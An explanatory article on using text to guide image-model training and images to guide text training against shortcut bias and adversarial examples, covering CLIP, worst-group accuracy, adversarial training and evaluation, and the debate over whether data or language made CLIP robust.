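# Using text to guide image training, and images to guide text training, against bias and adversarial attack

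## What cross-modal guidance is and how its benefits are measured

Cross-modal guidance is a family of methods for training machine-learning models that handle images, text or both. A signal from one modality (a kind of input, such as images or text) supervises or constrains how the model learns to handle another. Most often text guides images, as when class names or short descriptions shape the training of an image classifier. Images can also guide text. For example, some models answer questions about pictures largely from the wording of the question, and training with marked regions of the pictures can correct this. Researchers have tried such guidance mainly against two failures of ordinary training, reliance on shortcuts and vulnerability to adversarial examples.

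A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which most waterbirds had water behind them and most landbirds had land. On new photographs, it correctly classified 95% of landbirds on land but only 12.5% of waterbirds on land, where random guessing would have scored 50%, because it was mostly classifying the background.

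An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, then labelled the panda a gibbon. The two pictures look identical to a person, but *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that an adversarial change doesn't have to be invisible. It has to cause a mistake without changing the input's true class.

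### Encoders, CLIP and zero-shot classification

Much of this work builds on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). CLIP has two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. One takes images and the other takes text. Both produce embeddings of the same length, which lets researchers compare a picture directly with a sentence. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

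Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet. Training is contrastive. In each step CLIP receives a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, $N^2$ numbers in all. Only $N$ of those pairings are real. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ for a learned scaling factor, the loss is

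$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The left-hand term rewards the model for picking the right text for each image, and the right-hand term rewards it for picking the right image for each text. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, each step compares over a billion pairings. They had first tried predicting the exact words of each caption, but the model learned much more slowly that way and needed more compute than it did for matching texts to images.

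A model trained this way can label images in a dataset it has never trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text $t_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, such as "A photo of a gull". With $\phi$ for the image encoder and $\psi$ for the text encoder, the predicted class of an image $x$ is the one whose text lies closest:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \underset{k=1,\dots,K}{\arg\max}\ \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big).$$

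In a simplified example with two-number embeddings, an image has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), "waterbird" has (0.6, 0.8) and "landbird" has (1, 0). The image's similarity is 0.96 to "waterbird" and 0.80 to "landbird", so the answer is waterbird. A forest in the background or an attacker's noise would flip the answer if it turned the image's embedding to (0.96, 0.28), because the two similarities would swap.

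Used like this, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It did so without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. CLIP also lost less accuracy than comparable ImageNet models under distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Researchers dispute whether the language or the choice of training data explains this.

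### Shortcuts and worst-group accuracy

To measure reliance on a shortcut, a researcher needs test images where the shortcut points the wrong way. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, manufactured them. They cut birds out of a collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds went onto water and 95% of landbirds onto land. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the count for each group:

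| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, partly because there would otherwise be too few waterbirds on land for a reliable measurement.

The other dataset that recurs in this literature is CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and treated gender as the shortcut. The photographs were already skewed, with blond men in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, under 1%. CelebA results are not always comparable. For example, Gowda and colleagues use a skewed variant in which hair colour is the shortcut.

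Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. It needs reporting separately because a model can have a high average accuracy and still fail on small groups. Suppose a test set has 700 landbirds on land, 250 waterbirds on water, 40 landbirds on water and 10 waterbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the background gets the first two groups right and the last two wrong, so its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A second classifier that is right 90% of the time in every group scores 90% on both measures, so choosing by average accuracy would favour the first, even though it cannot recognise birds.

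Real models are less extreme, but the gap is large. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The gap persists when starting from CLIP. In *Cross-Modality Debiasing*, Pang, Hoang and Zhou (2024) trained a small extra layer on top of CLIP's image embeddings and got 95.3% on average and 44.2% in the worst group on CelebA.

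Average accuracies can mislead because they depend on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the skewed training set, which raises the average for a model that uses the shortcut. Gowda and colleagues report 62.6% overall for the bird classifier described above, but weighting its four group accuracies by the training-set counts in the table gives about 88%.

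Baseline accuracy also varies, by more than most reported improvements. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave Sagawa and colleagues a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% after 300 passes through the data and 6.7% after a single pass, while the average only fell from 97.3% to 93.8%. A method that appears to add 30 points may therefore have been compared with a weak baseline. Group DRO, which uses no language, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, it reached worst-group accuracies of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, but it requires someone to label the group of every training image. Text guidance is appealing largely because it avoids that work, although Pang and colleagues, who train without group labels, still use a validation set with group labels to decide when to stop.

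### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

For adversarial examples, the counterpart of worst-group accuracy is robust accuracy, the accuracy on inputs under attack. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy means little without the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 allows each value to change by at most two levels. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe changes of this size as completely imperceptible, and say that a user paying close attention might notice changes of 4/255. At 2/255, their attack reduced a large CLIP model's accuracy from 74.9% to 0.0% on ImageNet, and its average accuracy on thirteen other datasets from 73.1% to 0.0%.

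Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change can have a large effect with a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the total changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ the total shifts by more than 1,000 times the average size of a weight, although no single value changes visibly. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Their fast attack, which needs only one gradient computation, supports this argument.

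The standard defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an image with label $y$, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same objective to an existing model such as CLIP.

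Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximate search, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). From a starting point near the image, PGD repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss. Each pixel moves by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it. After a few repetitions, the trainer updates the weights on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary one. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with ten PGD steps per image and two passes through ImageNet, which took about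 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP originally.

### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

A failed attack does not prove that every attack would fail. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could lower the measured figure.

PGD can fail for numerical reasons. If all of a classifier's output scores are multiplied by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but the probability of the chosen class rounds to 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defence whose gradients were zero at almost every pixel for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant let PGD work again. The other common cause of failure is a badly chosen step size.

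Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that doesn't flatten when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses the model's gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so vanishing gradients don't protect a model against it. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases the robust accuracy was below the published figure, and for 13 models it was more than 10% below.

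Some PGD figures are still useful. In one of Croce and Hein's comparisons, replacing a well-chosen PGD with the self-adjusting version on the same loss lowered average robust accuracy across 43 models only from 54.84% to 54.00%. The drop is concentrated in particular models, which can't be identified from the PGD figure alone. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, but papers on CLIP often run only part of it. Schlarmann and colleagues, for example, used just the two PGD versions for their classification results.

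For models that write text, there is no equally settled test, and the choice of attack can greatly change the results. Schlarmann and colleagues put one of their fine-tuned CLIP encoders into OpenFlamingo, a large vision-language model (a language model connected to an image encoder so that it can describe images and answer questions about them). On a scale that compares captions with human ones, the model's captions at 2/255 scored 67.9 under an attack from earlier work and 30.4 under the team's own attack, which took 40 minutes instead of about five hours. Against a model with the original CLIP encoder, attempts to force a specific sentence as output succeeded 59.3% of the time with 500 attack steps and every time with 10,000.

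### Where one modality enters the other's training

Text or image information can come in at several points of the machinery described so far.

- As a target. Gowda and colleagues add a loss that makes the similarities among image embeddings resemble those among the embeddings of the class descriptions. TeCoA, a 2023 method for CLIP, uses class names as the targets in adversarial training. Pang and colleagues use text for the opposite purpose: they train image embeddings to be equally close to descriptions of opposed groups, such as men and women.
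- As a map of where to look. A person or another model marks the part of the image that matters, and training penalises answers that depend on other parts.
- As a direction for generating attacks. When the classifier consists of class texts, the loss that PGD climbs is computed from those texts, so the wording helps decide which perturbations the model meets in training.
- As a limit on how far features may move. Fine-tuning can wreck what CLIP already does well. The method in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the image's relations to texts to steer the changes, so that the original relations survive.
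- As a component of the network. Gowda and colleagues also try inserting a frozen block from a language model between the image encoder and the final classifier. No text goes in at all; the image features simply pass through layers whose weights come from language training.

One method can do several of these at once, which makes it harder to say which part produced a gain.

### What "transfer" can mean

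A guided model may improve on its own training task but gain little elsewhere, and papers use the word "transfer" for claims of quite different strength. The most common claim is transfer to new datasets in the same task. For adversarial fine-tuning, this is zero-shot robustness, the robust accuracy on datasets not used in the fine-tuning. Schlarmann and colleagues tested a CLIP model fine-tuned with TeCoA on ImageNet. At 2/255, its robust accuracy was 62.3% on ImageNet and averaged 43.6% on thirteen other datasets. Results on those thirteen ranged from 88.7% on a set of everyday objects to 5.8% on aircraft types, so the average hides large differences between datasets.

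An encoder's success in classification need not carry over to a new task, for example when an encoder hardened for classification is used in a model that writes captions. Schlarmann and colleagues give a technical reason for this. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so fine-tuning that preserves only cosine similarities can stretch or shrink embeddings arbitrarily without affecting classification. A vision-language model that takes in the raw embedding, however, may perform much worse.

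Another measure of benefit is transfer to other biases or attacks. Text that names the background as a nuisance does not obviously help with a link between gender and hair colour. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone, and found supporting evidence. But the conjecture covers only perturbations from the same allowed set, not larger perturbations or harmful pictures that nobody has perturbed.

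### Why an uninformative control is needed

Suppose a classifier is trained to pull its image embeddings towards text descriptions of the classes, and its worst-group accuracy rises. The content of the descriptions may have helped, for example because the description of a gull mentions webbed feet. But any fixed set of well-separated targets might have worked as well, or the extra loss term might only have reduced overfitting.

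A gain credited to guidance may come partly from regularisation. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with group DRO on CelebA, a much stronger penalty on large weights, with a lower learning rate to match, raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7%. The penalty contains no information about hair or gender. Group DRO supplied that information, and the same penalty did not help without it. But anyone who changed the guidance and the regularisation together would have credited the whole gain to the guidance.

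An uninformative control is a comparison run in which the guiding signal is random, shuffled or irrelevant and everything else stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues ran one for adversarial training. Their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples before adversarial training and 17.9% after it. To check whether any noise in the training images would have helped as much, they also trained on random noise of the same size. The error rate was still 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another, so the improvement came from the direction of the perturbation.

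Controls for text guidance differ in what they remove. Shuffling the descriptions among the classes keeps the same embeddings but breaks their match with the images. Replacing the embeddings with random vectors also removes the relations between classes, such as gulls being closer to terns than to woodpeckers. The natural control for a frozen language block is a block of the same shape with untrained weights, and for a map of important regions it is a map of random regions. The control should get as much tuning as the real method, since otherwise the comparison favors the real method. If shuffled descriptions help as much as the real ones, the method may still be worth using, but the meaning of the descriptions cannot explain the gain, and there is little reason to expect better descriptions to increase it.

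## Whether language supervision or training data made CLIP robust

When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, Radford and colleagues tested it on seven datasets with natural distribution shifts. These datasets contain unaltered images of common objects in less usual forms, such as sketches or video frames. A ResNet-101 network trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on them as on ImageNet's own test images. Zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets by up to 75%.

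Captions may have made CLIP robust because they can describe more than labels do. A label records only that a picture shows a banana, while a caption may mention that the banana is painted or half peeled, which could help a model learn what bananas have in common across pictures. But CLIP differed from ImageNet models in several ways at once, and Radford and colleagues themselves named its large, varied training set as another possible cause. The cause matters for any method that adds text to image training. If captions made CLIP robust, adding text to another model might do the same, but if the training images did, text may be little more than an easy way to collect them.

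### Comparing robustness at equal accuracy

Models that are more accurate on ImageNet usually do better under distribution shift too, so a fair comparison has to hold ordinary accuracy constant. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, used a measure called effective robustness. A researcher plots many ImageNet models by their accuracy on ImageNet and under shift, and fits a curve $\beta$ through them. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is its height above that curve:

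$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

For example, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test set, and CLIP models lose about 6. An ordinary model with 75% on ImageNet should get about 63% on ImageNetV2, so a CLIP model with 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of about 6 points. An ordinary model that improved to 80% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNetV2 would be more accurate, but its effective robustness would not increase.

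Training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, because the model moves to a lower point on the same curve. Fang and colleagues concluded from this that the number of images was not the cause. The remaining possible causes were the kind of images, the language used in training, the wording of the class descriptions at test time, and the contrastive loss.

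### The same photographs with captions and with labels

To separate the effect of language from that of the images, Fang and colleagues needed photographs with both a class label and a caption written by a person. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they looked up the originals and recovered the text for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. In the resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, the title, description or tags contain the class name for 94% of the images. But the text often describes the image poorly. For example, a photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night".

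They trained a CLIP model on the captions, and trained the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the labels. With all the images, the classifier was far more accurate on ImageNet, at 48.7% against 31.5%. The useful comparison is therefore with classifiers trained on fewer images, whose ImageNet accuracy is close to the CLIP model's:

| Trained on | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Artistic renditions | Sketches | ObjectNet |
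|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

On ImageNet the caption-trained model scores between the two classifiers, so if captions made no difference to robustness, it should also score between them on the shifted test sets. It does on ImageNetV2 and on artistic renditions, but it does worse than both on sketches and better than both on ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied angles against random backgrounds. The ObjectNet result slightly favours captions, but across all their runs Fang and colleagues found that the two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend, well below OpenAI's CLIP.

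Half a million captions may be too few for a text encoder to learn much. To test this, the researchers used the frozen text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve. They also replaced every caption with a template such as "A photo of a payphone". That raised ImageNet accuracy to 50.5%, so the extra words in the real captions, on balance, reduced accuracy on this task.

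In their second experiment, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a dataset of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robust models, but removed most of the language from the training. They first trained an image encoder with SimCLR, which learns to match two altered copies of the same picture and uses no text. Then they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images whose captions matched exactly one class, and trained the encoder to predict those classes.

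This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, while CLIP trained on the same dataset reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness. The model's labels still came from captions, but searching them for words uses language much more crudely than CLIP does. The comparison was slightly uneven because Fang and colleagues tuned their own model and took the CLIP figures from another team.

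Neither the test-time wording nor the contrastive loss explained much of CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred variations of the class descriptions, some padded with random words, and none raised effective robustness more than mixing in random guesses would. Image-only contrastive training on ImageNet produced little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the mix of training images accounted for almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that language helped indirectly. Web images already come with captions, so nobody has to label them consistently, which makes it practical to train on a very varied collection.

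### The reply in "Caption supervision enables robust learners"

*Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) uses "caption supervision" to mean any training that gets its labels from captions, including training a plain classifier on labels from a word search. By that definition, Fang and colleagues' YFCC classifier was caption-supervised too, so the two papers disagree less than the title suggests.

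Feuer and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same images, one with CLIP's contrastive loss on the captions and one with an ordinary classification loss on labels found by word search. The contrastive model was always more robust on YFCC, but the classifier was sometimes more robust on LAION and CC-12M, two other collections of captioned web images. They also objected that earlier comparisons, including Fang and colleagues', used models of low accuracy, and that trends among these may not hold for better models.

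To compare more accurate models, they built CaptionNet, a dataset that covers only 100 ImageNet classes. It combines images from four sources, including more than 50,000 newly labelled images. Each cell below gives accuracy on the ordinary test set, then average accuracy on four shifted test sets.

| Training images | Contrastive loss | Classification loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 (124,000) | 57.4% / 21.7% | 80.1% / 33.3% |
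| ImageNet-100, OpenImages and LAION (713,000) | 53.0% / 29.6% | 83.3% / 54.6% |
| ImageNet-100 and YFCC images from 1,000 classes (4.1 million) | 69.8% / 32.7% | 55.3% / 17.9% |

With the images held fixed, changing the loss and the labels moved accuracy under shift by 25 points in one direction and 15 in the other. Much of the apparent conflict with Fang and colleagues comes from the measure. Feuer and colleagues mainly report plain accuracy under shift, which gives a classifier with 83.3% on the ordinary test a large advantage over a model with 53.0%. The classifiers also learned from human labels where available, while the contrastive models learned from captions, so the training signals differed in quality as well as in kind.

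Fang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on YFCC was about as robust as CLIP, but Feuer and colleagues found that such classifiers were always less robust. The most likely reason for the difference is that Fang and colleagues first used SimCLR to train their encoder on all 14.8 million images, before any training with labels. Without that stage, their classifier reached at most 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet.

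Some of Feuer and colleagues' own figures support the case for training data. Using the same contrastive loss, a model trained on 14.8 million YFCC images scored 75.1% on the ordinary test and 42.7% under shift, while one trained on 13.7 million LAION images scored 74.1% and 52.3%. Changing the dataset raised accuracy under shift by almost 10 points, with nearly equal ordinary accuracy. But it changed the captions as well as the pictures, so the gain cannot be attributed to the pictures alone.

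Feuer and colleagues also tested the content of the captions by deleting every word that did not occur in the class names or test prompts. Ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6%, and accuracy under shift fell from 21.7% to 17.7%. The ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 0.378 to 0.372, which suggests that the deleted words helped general recognition more than robustness to shift. They conclude that captions help "primarily" by indirect means, as a filter for choosing images and a source of labels, which is close to the view of Fang and colleagues.

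### Controlled studies since 2022

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) disputes Fang and colleagues' conclusion with a mathematical argument. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, an ordinary classifier learns to look for grass, because cows vary a lot in appearance and grass hardly varies. In contrastive training, the model also has to match each cow with its own caption rather than another cow's, and grass doesn't help with that.

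In their simplified model, which has linear encoders, the similarity between an image with features $u$ and a text with features $v$ is approximately

$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance, over the training pairs, between feature $i$ in the images and feature $j$ in the texts. For example, let the animal feature average +1 for cows and −1 for other animals, with a variance of 1 within each class. Let the background be +1 for grass and −1 for sand, with nearly all training cows on grass and nearly all other animals on sand. The test prompt "cow" mentions only the animal.

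If the captions describe each animal fully, the animal feature gets a weight of 2, its total variance, and the background gets a weight of about 1, its covariance with the animal. A typical cow on sand then scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the model classifies it correctly because a positive score means "cow". If the captions are only labels, they leave out the differences between individual cows, so the animal's weight drops to 1. The same cow then scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the prediction is no better than chance.

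So the benefit depends on captions that describe what varies within a class. Flickr titles often don't, which may be why Fang and colleagues found no gain from them. If so, their experiment is better evidence about Flickr captions than about language in general. Xue and colleagues report that experiments with CLIP models trained on two captioned datasets support the theory, but its proofs cover a much simpler model than CLIP.

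Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, used ImageNet-Captions to study a different kind of robustness, resistance to favouring the classes that are most common in training. More descriptive captions made CLIP models more accurate and less biased towards common classes. But CLIP models trained on bare templates were also less biased than ordinary classifiers, which Wen and colleagues attributed partly to the training task. An ordinary classifier always chooses among all 1,000 classes, whereas a batch of 1,024 captions covers only about 600. When they made a classifier choose among a random subset of classes at each training step, its bias fell to about the level of the template-trained CLIP models, even though it was trained without language.

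In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of images used to train CLIP models while keeping the size of the training set roughly constant. Adding clip art, paintings and other non-photographic images, but no sketches, to a training set of mostly photographs raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. The same approach did not help with paintings, where accuracy went from 34.1% to 33.8%. They also cite 2024 work by Mayilvahanan and others, who removed the non-natural images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP then generalised about as poorly as ImageNet models.

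The added styles also helped ordinary classifiers, but CLIP still did better, so the images did not fully explain its advantage. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions could explain the rest. However, they wrote the captions for the added images from templates containing the class name, so any richness must have come from the captions of the original photographs.

A fourth comparison found no robustness advantage for language, but it was a poor test of the question. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP and DINO, which learns from images alone, on the same 10 million images, then fitted a simple classifier to each encoder's features using labelled images. CLIP reached 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO reached 66.4% and 53.5%. Language did help in telling similar things apart, with CLIP scoring 74.7% on car models and DINO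 54.1%.

Fitting a classifier with labels removes most of the robustness in question. When Radford and colleagues did this to CLIP in 2021, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. In Liu and colleagues' own results, OpenAI's original CLIP loses 10.6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the same as the original DINO, which learned only from ImageNet images. Because this test doesn't detect the original CLIP's advantage, it can't be used to determine where that advantage came from.

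### What predicts resistance to shortcuts across 194 models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models descended from CLIP, without training them further. The models come from 16 families, have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and learned from 24 datasets of between 13 million and 12.8 billion samples. The study measured worst-group accuracy on shortcuts, so it addresses a question related to Fang and colleagues' but different from it.

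One benchmark was CelebA, with gender as the shortcut for hair colour. The other was UrbanCars, which consists of composite pictures of city cars and country cars. It has two shortcuts, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow, so the hardest pictures show a country car in a city beside a city object, or the reverse. Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by each design factor and by each score, and computed how well the rankings agreed (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none):

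| Design factor | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models were more accurate on ImageNet but hardly better at resisting two shortcuts at once. The size of the training dataset lost less of its predictive power between the two tests. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of resistance to shortcuts. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

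Because larger models often have more training data, Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost an average of 4.2 on UrbanCars. But it did better on UrbanCars in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, with differences of up to 48 points, so the effect of model size here looks more unpredictable than harmful. The correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars performance also depends on how the class descriptions are worded. It rose from 0.05 to 0.19 with a different set of prompts, and the study counts 0.19 as statistically significant for another factor.

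Sarridis and colleagues' claim about data quality is weaker than it first appears. On UrbanCars, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered dataset, averaged 78.7%, while models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. The researchers attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but the averages also mix different model families. Models trained on CommonPool-1B, which the researchers describe as unfiltered, averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, the same as models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset from the same project. On CelebA, the DataComp-1B models led by 28 points.

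Correlations across public models are generally weak evidence because developers change data, architecture and training method together. In this study, 85 of the 194 models also belong to a single family, so there are far fewer independent cases than models. Most importantly, all 194 models learned from captions, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened without language. Finding out requires paired training runs on the same images, with and without language supervision, and a zero-shot test or something close to it. The pairs that Fang, Feuer, Kempf and their colleagues trained used at most about 15 million images, while the original CLIP used 400 million.

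## Using text descriptions to remove known shortcuts from image classifiers

Someone training a classifier on a biased dataset usually can't replace it with hundreds of millions of more varied images, but they can describe the task in words and may know which shortcut to expect. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) presents GALS, a method that uses a description of the object to guide which parts of an image a classifier uses. L-DRO, from Pang and colleagues, uses descriptions of the shortcut to keep a model from relying on it.

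### Turning a phrase into a map

For every image in Waterbirds, GALS starts from the same two phrases, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", which mention neither the two classes nor the backgrounds. CLIP computes the similarity between each phrase and a training image. Grad-CAM then uses the gradient of that similarity to estimate which parts of the image contributed most to it, producing a coarse 7 by 7 grid for each phrase. Petryk and colleagues average the two grids, enlarge the result to the size of the image and scale its values to run from 0 to 1. A pixel with a value near 1 probably belongs to the bird.

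With a map $A_i$ for every training image $X_i$, they train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\log\hat{y}_i + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{dy}{dX_i}\,(1-A_i)\right|.$$

The left-hand term is the usual classification loss over a batch of $m$ images. In the right-hand term, $dy/dX_i$ measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to each pixel, and the bars denote the sum of absolute values over all pixels. Suppose the output has the same sensitivity, 0.02, to a pixel of water with a map value of 0.1 and a pixel of the bird's wing with a map value of 0.9. The water pixel adds 0.02 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.018 to the penalty, and the wing pixel adds 0.02 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.002. The weight $\lambda$, which was 10,000 for Waterbirds, sets how much the penalty counts.

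The penalty comes from a 2017 method called Right for the Right Reasons, in which a person had to mark the irrelevant region of each image. GALS replaces this marking with a couple of phrases. The classifier still has to learn which details distinguish a waterbird from a landbird, and it doesn't need CLIP or any text after training.

### Whether the language made the difference

Petryk and colleagues tested GALS on the usual Waterbirds dataset and on a harder version in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. In the harder version, the background therefore predicts the training labels as well as the bird does. The averages below give the four groups equal weight.

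| | Usual version, average | Usual version, worst group | Harder version, average | Harder version, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 73.2% | 43.5% | 73.2% | 43.5% |
| Ordinary training | 86.9% | 73.1% | 69.8% | 34.3% |
| Attention learned without language | 86.0% | 65.0% | 72.2% | 41.6% |
| GALS | 89.1% | 76.5% | 79.7% | 56.7% |

GALS raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by 3.5 points on the usual version of the dataset and by 22.4 points, to 56.7%, on the harder one. The phrases helped most where the data did not settle what the classifier was supposed to learn. Even so, accuracy on the harder version was not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

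The third row is the Attention Branch Network (ABN), which learns its own attention map from the class labels. GALS beat it in the worst group by 11.5 points on the usual version and 15.1 on the harder one, so adding an attention mechanism was not enough to get the gain. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GALS's maps, because ABN also has a different architecture and loss, and it used the ordinary network's learning rates while GALS had its own search. Petryk and colleagues did not train GALS with random maps or maps from other images, so we can't tell how much a penalty on arbitrary regions would have helped.

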